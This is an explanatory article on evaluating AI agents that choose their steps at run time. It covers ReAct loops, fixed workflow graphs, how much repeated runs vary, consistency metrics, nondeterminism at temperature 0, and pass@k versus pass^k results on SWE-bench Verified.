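# Evaluating AI Agents That Choose Their Steps at Run Time

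## How a ReAct agent builds its path, and what a fixed graph leaves out

A language-model agent consists of a language model that calls tools in a loop and the program that runs the loop. The tools are software, such as a web search, a shell command or a calendar lookup. The model makes a tool call by outputting a tool's name and arguments. The program, which developers call the scaffold, gives the model its instructions and list of tools, runs each tool the model calls, and adds the result to the model's next input. Companies use agents for tasks such as repairing software and answering customers.

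In the most common design, the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, so the full sequence isn't known until the work is over. This makes these agents flexible but hard to score, compare, monitor and speed up, because much of the existing tooling for those jobs starts from a diagram of steps drawn in advance.

### The loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the design its name, a contraction of "reasoning" and "acting". At step t the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is everything it has observed and done so far. A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action in that context, and the language model serves as the policy. Earlier agents chose only from a set A of actions in the outside world. *ReAct* widens the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all text, and calls a piece of text from L a thought. A thought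 changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context on which the next choice depends.

ReAct's question-answering experiments gave the model three actions on Wikipedia. search[entity] returned the first five sentences of a page, or five similar page names if the page didn't exist; lookup[string] returned the next sentence containing a string; and finish[answer] ended the attempt. The model, PaLM-540B, had no extra training, only a few worked examples in its prompt. It wrote a thought and an action, the scaffold ran the action and appended the observation, and the cycle repeated until the model called finish or reached a step limit. The limit was seven steps on HotpotQA, whose questions need two or more Wikipedia passages, and five on FEVER, a set of claims to verify.

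ReAct's thoughts improved the agent's scores somewhat, from 25.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA and from 58.9% to 60.9% on FEVER. On HotpotQA it still trailed plain step-by-step reasoning without tools, which scored 29.4%. Yao and colleagues also read a sample of failed attempts. In 23% of these failures, a search had returned empty or useless results and the model had trouble recovering. Another frequent error, peculiar to ReAct, was that the model repeated the same thought and action over and over. Both errors happen in the steps the agent takes, so a reader who saw only the wrong answer would miss them.

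Agents still use the ReAct loop, although PaLM is long obsolete. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the basis of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In the current form, each model response has up to three parts: thinking text, a message, and one or more tool calls. The scaffold runs the calls, appends the response and the results to the history, and sends the longer history back to the model. The run ends when a response contains no tool call.

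So nobody knows the length of a run in advance either. Yuan and colleagues ran Claude Code on five benchmarks with two open-weight models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, each with its thinking mode on and off. Most combinations averaged between 12 and 62 turns per task, where a turn is one response with tool calls plus their results. The longest run took 786 turns and came from Gemma with thinking off on a data-analytics benchmark, where 95.4% of the agent's 2,757 attempts to edit a file failed and it kept retrying. Gemma averaged 108.8 turns on that benchmark with thinking off, compared with 18.0 with thinking on.

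### One task, two runs

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's meeting with Ana to the first free slot on Friday and tell her. The agent has five tools: find_contact, find_event, get_free_slots, update_event and send_message. Here are two executions of that request.

| Step | Run A | Result | Run B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_event | Thursday meeting, with Ana's address | find_contact | Ana's address |
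| 2 | get_free_slots | Friday 10:00 is first | find_event | Thursday meeting |
| 3 | update_event | moved to 10:00 | get_free_slots | Friday 10:00 is first |
| 4 | send_message | sent | update_event | error: 10:00 has just gone |
| 5 | | | get_free_slots | Friday 11:30 is first |
| 6 | | | update_event | moved to 11:30 |
| 7 | | | send_message | sent |

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, so the table shows two runs. A run's trace, which many papers call a "trajectory", is the ordered record of its actions, observations and costs. Its path is the sequence of tool names in the trace. Run A's path has four names and run B's has seven.

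Both runs did what the user asked, but they differ for two unrelated reasons. At step 1, the contexts were identical, but the model made different calls because a language model samples its output from a probability distribution. At step 4 of run B, the difference came from outside the agent, because somebody else had taken the slot. After either kind of split, the contexts no longer match, so every later choice depends on a different history.

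The path also omits the result of each call. In run B, the first update_event call failed, but the path only lists the name twice, so the agent could equally have moved the meeting successfully and then decided to move it again. When a model issues two calls in a single response, as current scaffolds allow, the order of their names in the path reflects how the calls were logged more than any decision by the model.

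### Template, realized graph and trace

The alternative to the loop is a fixed workflow, a graph of steps and permitted transitions that a developer writes before seeing any task. In Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, code written beforehand directs the steps of a workflow, while the model directs the steps of an agent. A workflow may still contain model calls, even one that sorts requests into branches, as long as a developer wrote the branches. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where no one can predict the number of steps or hardcode a path, and warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

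People use "workflow" to mean the plan, what happened, or the log of what happened. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 77 works, defines the three separately.

A template is a reusable specification (V, E, Φ, Σ, A) that exists before any input arrives. V is the set of steps and E the set of directed edges between them. Φ holds the settings of each step, such as its prompt, its model and its tool descriptions. Σ is the rule for what runs next, and A is the set of changes the system may make to the graph, such as switching a step on.

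A realized graph is the structure that a particular run used. It can be the whole template, part of it, or the result of permitted changes made before or during the run. For run A, it is a chain of four steps. For run B, it is a chain of seven nodes if each call gets its own node. If each tool gets one node instead, the graph has five nodes and a cycle between get_free_slots and update_event.

An execution trace is the sequence τ = {(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ, cₜ)} for t = 1 to T, where sₜ is the state of the system or environment, aₜ the action, oₜ the observation returned and cₜ the cost in tokens, time or money. (In the ReAct paper, c stands for context.) The trace includes the error at step 4 of run B, which the realized graph may omit.

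Yue and colleagues then classify systems on two scales. The first is when the structure is settled, which can be offline (before deployment), before execution (once for each input) or during execution. The second is how far the structure can change at run time. "None" means it can't change, "select" means the system switches parts of a larger ready-made graph on or off, "generate" means it builds a new graph for the input, and "edit" means it adds, removes or rewires steps during the run. A system handling the meeting task could fall anywhere on these scales.

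| When | How far | What it would look like for the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | None | A developer writes find_event, get_free_slots, update_event, send_message, with one retry |
| Before execution | Select | The system keeps or drops a ready-made find_contact step, depending on the request |
| Before execution | Generate | A model writes a plan for this request and the scaffold then carries it out |
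| During execution | Edit | After the failed update, the system adds steps that were in no plan |

The workflow in the first row is static even though it includes a retry. Under these definitions, a branch such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" leaves a workflow static because the developer wrote the branch into the template. A workflow is also static if its template contains loops or random choices.

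A ReAct agent can be classified at either extreme without any change in its behavior, depending on how finely its graph is drawn. If the template is a model step and a tool step with arrows between them, it never changes, so the agent counts as offline and "none", the most rigid grade. If each tool call is its own node, the graph grows by one node at every step based on the last result, so the agent belongs at the opposite end, during execution and "edit".

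### Two graphs, neither of much use

The same oddity shows up as soon as someone tries to draw the meeting agent in advance.

A graph without cycles has a longest path, and every route through it can be listed before the first run. With five tools to choose from at each of seven steps, there are 5⁷ = 78,125 possible paths of exactly seven calls, or 97,655 if shorter paths count as well. At twelve calls, the low end of the averages that Yuan and colleagues report, there are more than 244 million. These counts ignore the arguments, so moving the meeting to 10:00 and moving it to midnight count as the same step.

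The graph need not be large, because paths can share nodes. Seven columns of five tools each, with an arrow from every tool to every tool in the next column, need only 35 nodes and 150 arrows to contain all 78,125 sequences. But that graph rules out nothing except an eighth step. If the designer wants to rule out messaging Ana before the meeting has moved, whether send_message is allowed depends on what came earlier. The designer then has to split the nodes by history, and so must again decide in advance which sequences are acceptable.

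Most of the 78,125 paths make little sense, such as calling send_message seven times in a row. The figure counts every path the loop permits, so the number of different paths a real agent takes on one task has to be measured.

If the graph can contain cycles, it needs only two nodes, one for the model and one for the tools, with an arrow each way and an exit. The create_agent function in LangChain, a popular library for building agents, makes a graph of this shape by default. Runs A and B both fit it, as do a run that messages Ana and never uses the calendar and a run that calls get_free_slots until the budget is gone. Because every possible sequence of steps fits, an evaluator learns nothing about a run from the fact that it fits the graph.

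A graph fixed in advance is still useful. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents APSIS, an analyser that finds faults in how a workflow's steps are connected without running the workflow. Its main example has three steps, research, analyze and verify, where verify always returns control to analyze, with no way to exit. A runaway loop like this once cost $47,000 on a job that should have cost less than $50. In tests on 135 faulty workflows and their repaired versions, the frameworks' built-in checks found none of the faults. APSIS found 84% of them, and 91% of its warnings were correct.

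APSIS even found a fault in LangChain's create_agent. In some circumstances, the code that picks the next node chose the model step, which the default graph did not list as a permitted target, and the program crashed. So even a two-node cycle is worth checking. A check can show whether an exit exists, whether each named target is real, which tools the model can reach, and whether the dangerous ones require human approval, but not the order in which the model will call them. Chen and colleagues point out that the designer of an ordinary business process writes the condition that ends a loop, while the end of an agent's loop may depend only on a value the model produces. Somebody has to add a limit by hand, as Yao and colleagues did when they capped their runs at seven and five steps.

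### Two replies

Every run has a realized graph once it is finished, as Yue and colleagues point out, and they call a system dynamic when some of that structure is settled at run time. A realized graph is useful for finding out what went wrong or comparing runs, but it comes too late to block a bad step or reserve computing capacity. It also describes only one run. The realized graph of run A contains no find_contact and no retry, so anyone who used it as the specification would mark run B as deviating at its first call, although run B was correct.

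The other reply, which is harder to answer, is that a competent developer would write down only the few of the 78,125 paths that make sense, with branches and retries for the usual problems. For the meeting, the workflow could find the event, look up Ana's contact if the record lacks her address, get Friday's free slots, update the event, and then send the message. If the update failed, the workflow would go back to fetching the slots, up to three times. This workflow has one cycle and one optional step. It would follow run A exactly, and in run B's circumstances it would reach the same result with its calls in a slightly different order. Unlike the bare loop, it cannot message Ana before moving the meeting.

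For this task, the reply succeeds, and not every difference between runs needs an agent to handle it. Much of the variation between A and B was either immaterial (who looks up the address, and when) or predictable to anyone who has used a shared calendar. Yue and colleagues suggest that a static design is often enough when the set of possible steps is small enough to search, the results can be judged reliably, and the work is repetitive enough to justify the effort. They offer this as a pattern across papers, not a law, and booking meetings seems to fit it.

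A pre-written graph cannot handle problems that its author did not anticipate. There may be two Anas in the address book, two meetings with Ana on Thursday, or no free time on Friday. Each of these can have its own branch, but only after someone has thought of it. A ReAct agent gets the unexpected result in its context and can respond to it, for example by asking the user which Ana they mean. It can also respond badly, as in the 786-turn run, where the agent was completely free to change course but kept repeating a failing edit. The loop allows the agent to respond, but how well it does so depends on the model. Whether hand-written workflows match agents in practice is a separate, empirical question.

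Developers can also combine the two approaches by putting pre-written structure around a loop, as Yao and colleagues did in the original ReAct paper. When ReAct reached its step limit without an answer, the system took a majority vote over 21 attempts made without tools. This fixed branch raised the HotpotQA score from 27.4% to 35.1%. Most of the gain came from the quality of the fallback, which scored 33.4% on its own, but the combination scored higher than either method alone.

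The disagreement is about how much of the variation in a given kind of work fits categories that someone could list beforehand. Listing them is easy for calendar tasks but much harder for software repair, because, as Anthropic notes, the number of files to change and the nature of each change depend on the task. Yue and colleagues reserve editing during execution for settings like this, where partial work reveals information that an initial plan could not have used.

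Much of the research on agents' paths has used a coding benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 human-checked GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects, as described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The agent receives an issue and the code, edits the code, and succeeds if the edited code passes a set of tests the agent never saw. The standard scaffold in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluations is effectively ReAct, a plain loop in which the model takes one action and sees the output before taking the next.

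The benchmark has become a poor measure of skill, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that an audit of 138 problems that a strong model often failed found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In a separate test, every frontier model could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. Such memory could affect paths as well as scores, since a model that can recall which file holds the bug has less need to search for it.

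## Ten runs of the same agent on the same task

The two runs of the meeting agent took different paths to the same result. To find out how common this is, researchers keep the task, model and scaffold fixed, run the agent many times, and compare the traces.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on 200 HotpotQA questions, ten times per question, for 8,000 runs. The agent was a ReAct loop with three tools. Search returned the titles of documents that matched a query, Retrieve returned the text of one document, and Finish submitted the answer. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the evidence. The last two columns below split the questions by the number of different action sequences in their ten runs.

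| Model | Distinct sequences per ten runs | Mean steps | Correct overall | Correct, 2 sequences or fewer | Correct, 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 5.4 | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 4.7 | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% |

These path counts depend partly on the model's sampling settings, including temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The main experiment used a temperature of 0.7. In a smaller test at temperature 0, with 20 questions and five runs each, Claude and Gemini produced one sequence per question, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 and Llama 2.3. Even at 0.7, Gemini's runs were almost all identical until Mehta changed a second sampling setting.

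Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical runs either, because servers process requests in batches and the arithmetic can vary slightly. *ReFold* (2026), which tests a way of shortening an agent's history, ran seven configurations twice at temperature 0. In six of them, the number of solved tasks changed by at most three out of 50, but between two and seven tasks went from solved to unsolved, and between two and seven went from unsolved to solved.

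### Agreement as a sign of error

Every model was less accurate on the questions where runs scattered. The gap ranged from 17.6 percentage points for Llama to 45.3 for Gemini. But hard questions could cause both the scatter and the errors, so Mehta sorted the questions by the four models' average accuracy.

On the 132 easy questions, those with consistent runs still scored higher, by 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, but Claude showed no advantage. On the 32 medium questions, all four models showed an advantage, though some of the groups had only six or nine questions. On the 36 hard questions, the advantage reversed for three of the models because their runs often agreed on a wrong answer. Some of that reversal came from strict marking. For example, "Kelly Osbourne" was marked wrong because the answer key had "Kelly Lee Osbourne". Under a more lenient score, all four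 models showed an advantage on the hard questions.

Mehta also correlated the number of sequences with accuracy while controlling for difficulty. The correlation was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Difficulty therefore explains much of the raw gap, and the remaining correlation is substantial only for Gemini. The control may be a little too strict, since each model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty score.

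An operator can run the agent three times and take the most common answer, which is a majority vote, or use a filter that accepts an answer only when all three runs agree and otherwise abstains. Both methods compare only the final answers, not the paths. In Mehta's data, voting raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. The filter raised accuracy on the answered questions to 87–88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but left only 54–62% of questions answered. It barely helped Gemini, whose accuracy was 73.4% with the filter and 72.2% without it.

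Voting can correct an error only if other runs avoid it. Mehta attributes the small gains to early mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person, which determine what the agent reads afterwards and which several runs share. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the runs followed at most two sequences and most runs were wrong. A filter can't catch most of these questions either, but it removes many on which the answers vary widely.

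The two gains aren't really comparable, because the filter is allowed to skip questions. Claude's figures work out to about 109 right answers and 15 wrong ones with the filter, compared with 163 right and 37 wrong from single runs on all 200 questions. The filter is worth using only where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

Later studies support using agreement between runs as a warning sign, but they differ on how to measure it. A common metric for comparing measures is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared several measures on five models. On the function-calling benchmark BFCL-v4, agreement between runs had an AUROC of about 0.71 to 0.77 for four of the models. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the best measure varied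 with the model and the type of customer. In one case, a judge model compared runs of GPT-4o-mini on telecom support, where only 11% of tasks succeeded. The resulting agreement score had an AUROC of 0.34, worse than guessing, because the judge was mostly comparing failures with other failures.

It's also unclear whether repeated runs are better than asking the model how confident it is. Mehta found that they were, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74, against 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and found that stated confidence averaged 0.769, ahead of the best existing agreement measure at 0.729. Asking also takes far less computation than running the agent ten times.

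Variation between runs also affects comparisons of models. Mehta drew one run per question for each model, ranked the four models, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of the draws, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs. Most of these errors probably involve close pairs, since Claude led GPT-5 by 1.9 points and Llama led Gemini by 1.5. The rate would be lower for models with wider gaps and higher for a leaderboard with many close scores.

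### Same tools, different arguments

A count of distinct sequences does not show whether two runs differ in one call or have nothing in common. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses graded measures instead. The study had 19 office tasks, such as finding a free slot or emailing a contact, and ten simulated tools with typed arguments (named fields such as a date or a recipient). The tools always returned the same output for the same input. Six models, among them GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, did each task ten times at a temperature of 1.0, which produced 1,140 traces.

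Tool sequence similarity compares two paths s and s′:

similarity = 1 − d(s, s′) / max(|s|, |s′|)

Here d is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one path into the other, and |s| is the number of calls in s. The score for a task is the average over all pairs of runs, and ten runs give 45 pairs.

In the meeting example, turning run A's path into run B's takes three insertions: find_contact at the start, then a second get_free_slots and a second update_event. The longer path has seven calls, so the similarity is 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, or about 0.57.

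Argument consistency compares two runs step by step. For each step that both runs reach, the score is the number of argument values the two calls share divided by the number of distinct values across both calls. If both runs call update_event for the same meeting and day but choose different times, they share two of four distinct values, so the step scores 0.5. If they call different tools, the step scores 0.

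Tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. Yagubyan concludes that agents reliably repeat a procedure but vary the details they fill in. Vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", lowered both scores. Argument consistency was 0.52 on these requests and 0.72 on the other tasks, a bigger effect than the choice of model had.

Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes from the measures themselves. Run B calls find_contact first, so its next three calls come one step later than the matching calls in run A. The two runs never call the same tool at the same step, so their argument consistency is 0, even though both looked up the same meeting. Yagubyan acknowledges that the step-by-step alignment mixes the two kinds of difference.

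### Where runs first diverge

Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two calls, and recommends checking just those calls against a reference trace, a recorded run used as the standard. But the runs averaged only 1.9 calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones, so the first two calls were most of the run.

On HotpotQA, where runs averaged four to five steps, Llama's runs had split by step 2 on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude's and GPT-5's. Llama was right on 71.7% of the questions where its runs split early and 85.8% of those where they split later.

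This is hard to reconcile with another of Mehta's figures, an agreement of 0.27 between two randomly chosen runs at step 2. If all ten Llama runs took the same actions through step 2 on about half the questions, two randomly chosen runs should agree at that point at least half the time. The 0.27 figure comes from a 100-question subset, but that could hardly explain so large a difference. The two analyses may define an action differently, for instance if only one counts a reworded search as a new action.

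Early agreement is also a poor predictor of failure. For Mehta's agents, agreement at step 2 predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Bouchard and Chauhan found that agreement on the first action typically predicted outcomes at near-chance levels on τ²-bench, where the agent usually opens with a message to the customer regardless of what happens later. Checking the first two calls may show that a run is unusual, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the run will fail.

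### Are differences in arguments harmless?

Yagubyan also scored each trace for correctness. Model–task pairs with a tool sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument consistency did not correlate significantly with correctness (r = 0.12), and Yagubyan calls differences in arguments "benign".

The scoring favours this conclusion. A run that left out a required tool failed by definition, so part of the link between tool sequences and correctness is built in. The checks on arguments were looser. An email about a moved meeting passed if it went to Alice and mentioned 3pm, and for "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" any call to the calendar tool passed. A correlation of 0.12 is also not strong evidence of no effect. Even with all 114 model–task pairs, it is compatible with a true value from about −0.07 to 0.30, and the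 correlation for tool sequences was only 0.32.

Some differences are harmless, such as "Ana" and "ana" in a search that ignores capitals, but others change the outcome, such as moving the meeting to midnight instead of 10:00. The measure that Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) present in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* gives two calls to the same tool a distance of 0 if their arguments are equivalent, 1 if the arguments lead to different outcomes, and 0.5 if the case is ambiguous. A language-inference model classifies the arguments, so the measure is only as good as that model's accuracy in classifying what they do in each tool.

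Yagubyan's result reverses on newer models and longer tasks. Ma and colleagues tested both measures on household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), app tasks that the agent carries out in code (AppWorld), and online shopping (WebShop). Argument consistency predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.674 for tool sequence similarity. They then ran their own measure with and without arguments. Including arguments raised its score for GPT-5.4-mini from 0.807 to 0.907 on the household tasks, where the command "go to" made up 41–60% of all steps and only its argument specified the destination. On AppWorld, where the agents used between 173 and 227 different functions, the measure did slightly better without arguments.

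So how much the arguments matter depends on how the tool designer divided the work between tool names and arguments. If a calendar has separate tools for moving and cancelling a meeting, the path shows which one the agent chose, but with a single edit_event tool, that choice appears only in an argument. Arguments can also show that one step used the result of another, which the path alone cannot prove.

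### Do any two runs follow the same path?

On short tasks with few tools, different runs of an agent often follow the same path, contrary to some developers' claim that no two runs do. If ten runs contain 2.3 or even 4.2 distinct sequences, most runs follow the same sequence as another run. Yagubyan's models averaged only 1.6 to 3.3 distinct tool sequences per task.

Two runs of the same agent on the same task are less likely to make identical calls throughout as the runs get longer. If two runs that have matched so far make the same next call 90% of the time, the chance that they match for n calls is 0.9ⁿ.

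| Calls per run | Chance that two runs match throughout | Expected matching pairs among ten runs (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 29.5 |
| 12 | 28% | 12.7 |
| 30 | 4% | 1.9 |
| 53 | 0.4% | 0.2 |

Real agents don't have a constant rate of agreement, but on HotpotQA, questions that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.74. Length may not be the only cause, since harder questions take longer. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, warn about confusing length with difficulty in coding tasks. They cite earlier work in which the link between long runs and failure largely reversed once the researchers controlled for difficulty.

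In AppWorld, where runs averaged 16 to 28 steps, Ma and colleagues found that the number of distinct sequences barely predicted success, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.53. For Qwen, the confidence interval ran only from 0.50 to 0.51. An interval that narrow means nearly every task had the same count, and in runs this long the count was almost certainly ten out of ten.

However, runs that diverge can converge again. Ma and colleagues merge the runs of a task into one graph, in which each node is a situation, such as where the agent is and what it holds. They measure how often pairs of runs take the same action from the same node, even if they reach it at different steps. When Qwen had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet, five of ten runs looked around first and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs agreed, a score of 0.44. All ten runs later reached a second countertop and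 took the same actions from there on. Several of the runs followed different paths overall, but they differed only in how they searched.

Newer models also take different paths on repeated runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied the same edit-distance formula to 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task and temperature 0 wherever the model allowed it. The agents used a similar mix of actions from run to run but varied the order. They were generally more consistent on structured customer-service tasks than on open-ended research questions, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways.

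Coding agents show that length isn't the only thing that matters. Mehta repeated the HotpotQA experiment on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs per task for each of four models, or 1,000 runs in all. The only tool was a shell, which accepts any command the model types. If actions are identified by tool name, every path is a series of "bash" calls, and two runs can differ only in length. If each command counts as an action instead, adding an option to a file search creates a new path.

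Mehta avoided the choice by comparing only the number of steps, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It was 17.7% for Claude, 30.3% for GPT-5, 46.8% for Gemini and 68.9% for Llama. The models ranked in the same order on HotpotQA, so Mehta concludes that consistency is a stable property of a model.

A companion paper, *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), makes that conclusion doubtful. It compares the commands themselves on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, in runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as well as Claude and GPT-5. The similarity between the command sequences of two runs averaged 0.32 for Gemini, 0.13 for Claude, 0.12 for Llama and 0.07 for GPT-5. Variation in step counts barely correlated with variation in commands (r = 0.14). Claude's runs were steady in length but didn't repeat the same commands. GPT-5's runs were the shortest, at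 10.5 steps on average, yet the least alike, so even short runs can differ widely when the agent has an open-ended tool.

An agent can make the same mistake in runs that otherwise have little in common. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and failed the tests every time. The same happened on 33 tasks for Llama, seven for Claude and four for Gemini. In one of these tasks, the library Astropy was silently converting a user's data to another type, and the correct fix was to delete the four lines responsible. In all five runs, Claude spent 30 to 50 steps adding a warning about the conversion instead of removing it.

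## 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified: what varying paths do to a score

A benchmark score averages the outcomes of hundreds of tasks, so luck on single tasks should partly cancel out. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much luck remains, using 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified.

The researchers used three open-weight models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a coding model with 123 billion parameters. Each model worked in two scaffolds. The researchers wrote one, nano-agent, themselves to be sure that no model had trained on it. DeepSWE-preview was trained in the other, R2E-Gym. Each model-scaffold pair ran at the developers' recommended temperature and again at 0, which makes 12 configurations. Each configuration completed ten sweeps,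 each consisting of one run on every one of the 500 tasks. The agents made 1.88 million tool calls, about 31 per run.

| Model and temperature | nano-agent: mean score and standard deviation | R2E-Gym: mean score and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
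| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between a configuration's best and worst sweep ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At its recommended temperature in R2E-Gym, Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% across sweeps with identical settings. A developer who edited the prompt between the lowest and highest of those sweeps could have reported a five-point improvement even if the edit had no effect.

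Some differences in the table are far too large to be luck. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, so the scaffold mattered much more than the sweep.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix the path

A model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so in theory every run of a task should be identical.

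In practice, each token's score is a sum of many rounded numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On a server, the order can change with the hardware, how the software splits work among processors, and how many other requests are in the same batch. The discrepancy rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and from then on the two runs have different contexts. Timing can also change the results that tools return, and no model setting controls that.

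In the table, the standard deviation is higher at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature in four of six comparisons, and equal in the other two. This is weak evidence of an increase, since a standard deviation calculated from only ten sweeps is itself uncertain by about a quarter. But the table shows no sign of the stability that developers hope to get from temperature 0, and the setting can lower scores. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's scores barely changed. Many current agents can't use temperature 0 at all because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, reasoning models don't let the user set a temperature.

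Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs token by token. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair first differed at the fifth token after the shared prompt, and setting the temperature to 0 delayed this only to token 56. For Qwen3-32B, temperature 0 delayed the first difference from token 9 to token 32. Runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to make Paginator, a class in the web framework Django, work in an ordinary Python loop. The reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file. It found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second run searched a whole directory, examined the code more widely and solved the task.

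The example shows that a trivial difference in wording can lead to opposite results, but it doesn't show how often this happens. If almost every pair of runs splits this early, then most pairs in which both runs succeed do too, so the position of the first different token can't explain which runs fail. In the studies of shorter tasks, agreement on an agent's first actions also predicted success poorly.

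### At least one success, or all successes

Two measures describe how this variation affects repeated use of an agent. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Code-generation researchers already used pass@k when *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k. pass@k suits a programmer with good tests, who can discard four bad programs and keep the fifth, while pass^k suits a company that needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

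Suppose an agent has run a task m times and succeeded c times. The estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks.

With 6 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three runs. Four of these groups contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120 = 0.967. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120 = 0.167. Counting groups avoids the bias that comes from cubing the observed success rate, which gives 0.6³ = 0.216. Cubing treats 0.6 as the agent's exact success rate and, on average, overstates pass^3.

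| Configuration | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym, temperature 1.0 | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent, temperature 0.2 | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

Subtracting the first column from the last gives the share of tasks on which five runs should produce both successes and failures. This is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1% for Devstral-2. The paper's introduction and conclusion confusingly give the largest gap between best and worst case as 24.9 points, which is smaller than both figures. In the results, 24.9 points is the rise from pass@1 to pass@5 for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, and only this reading fits the other numbers.

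If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together, so the agent must solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. For a large group in between, the result varies from run to run.

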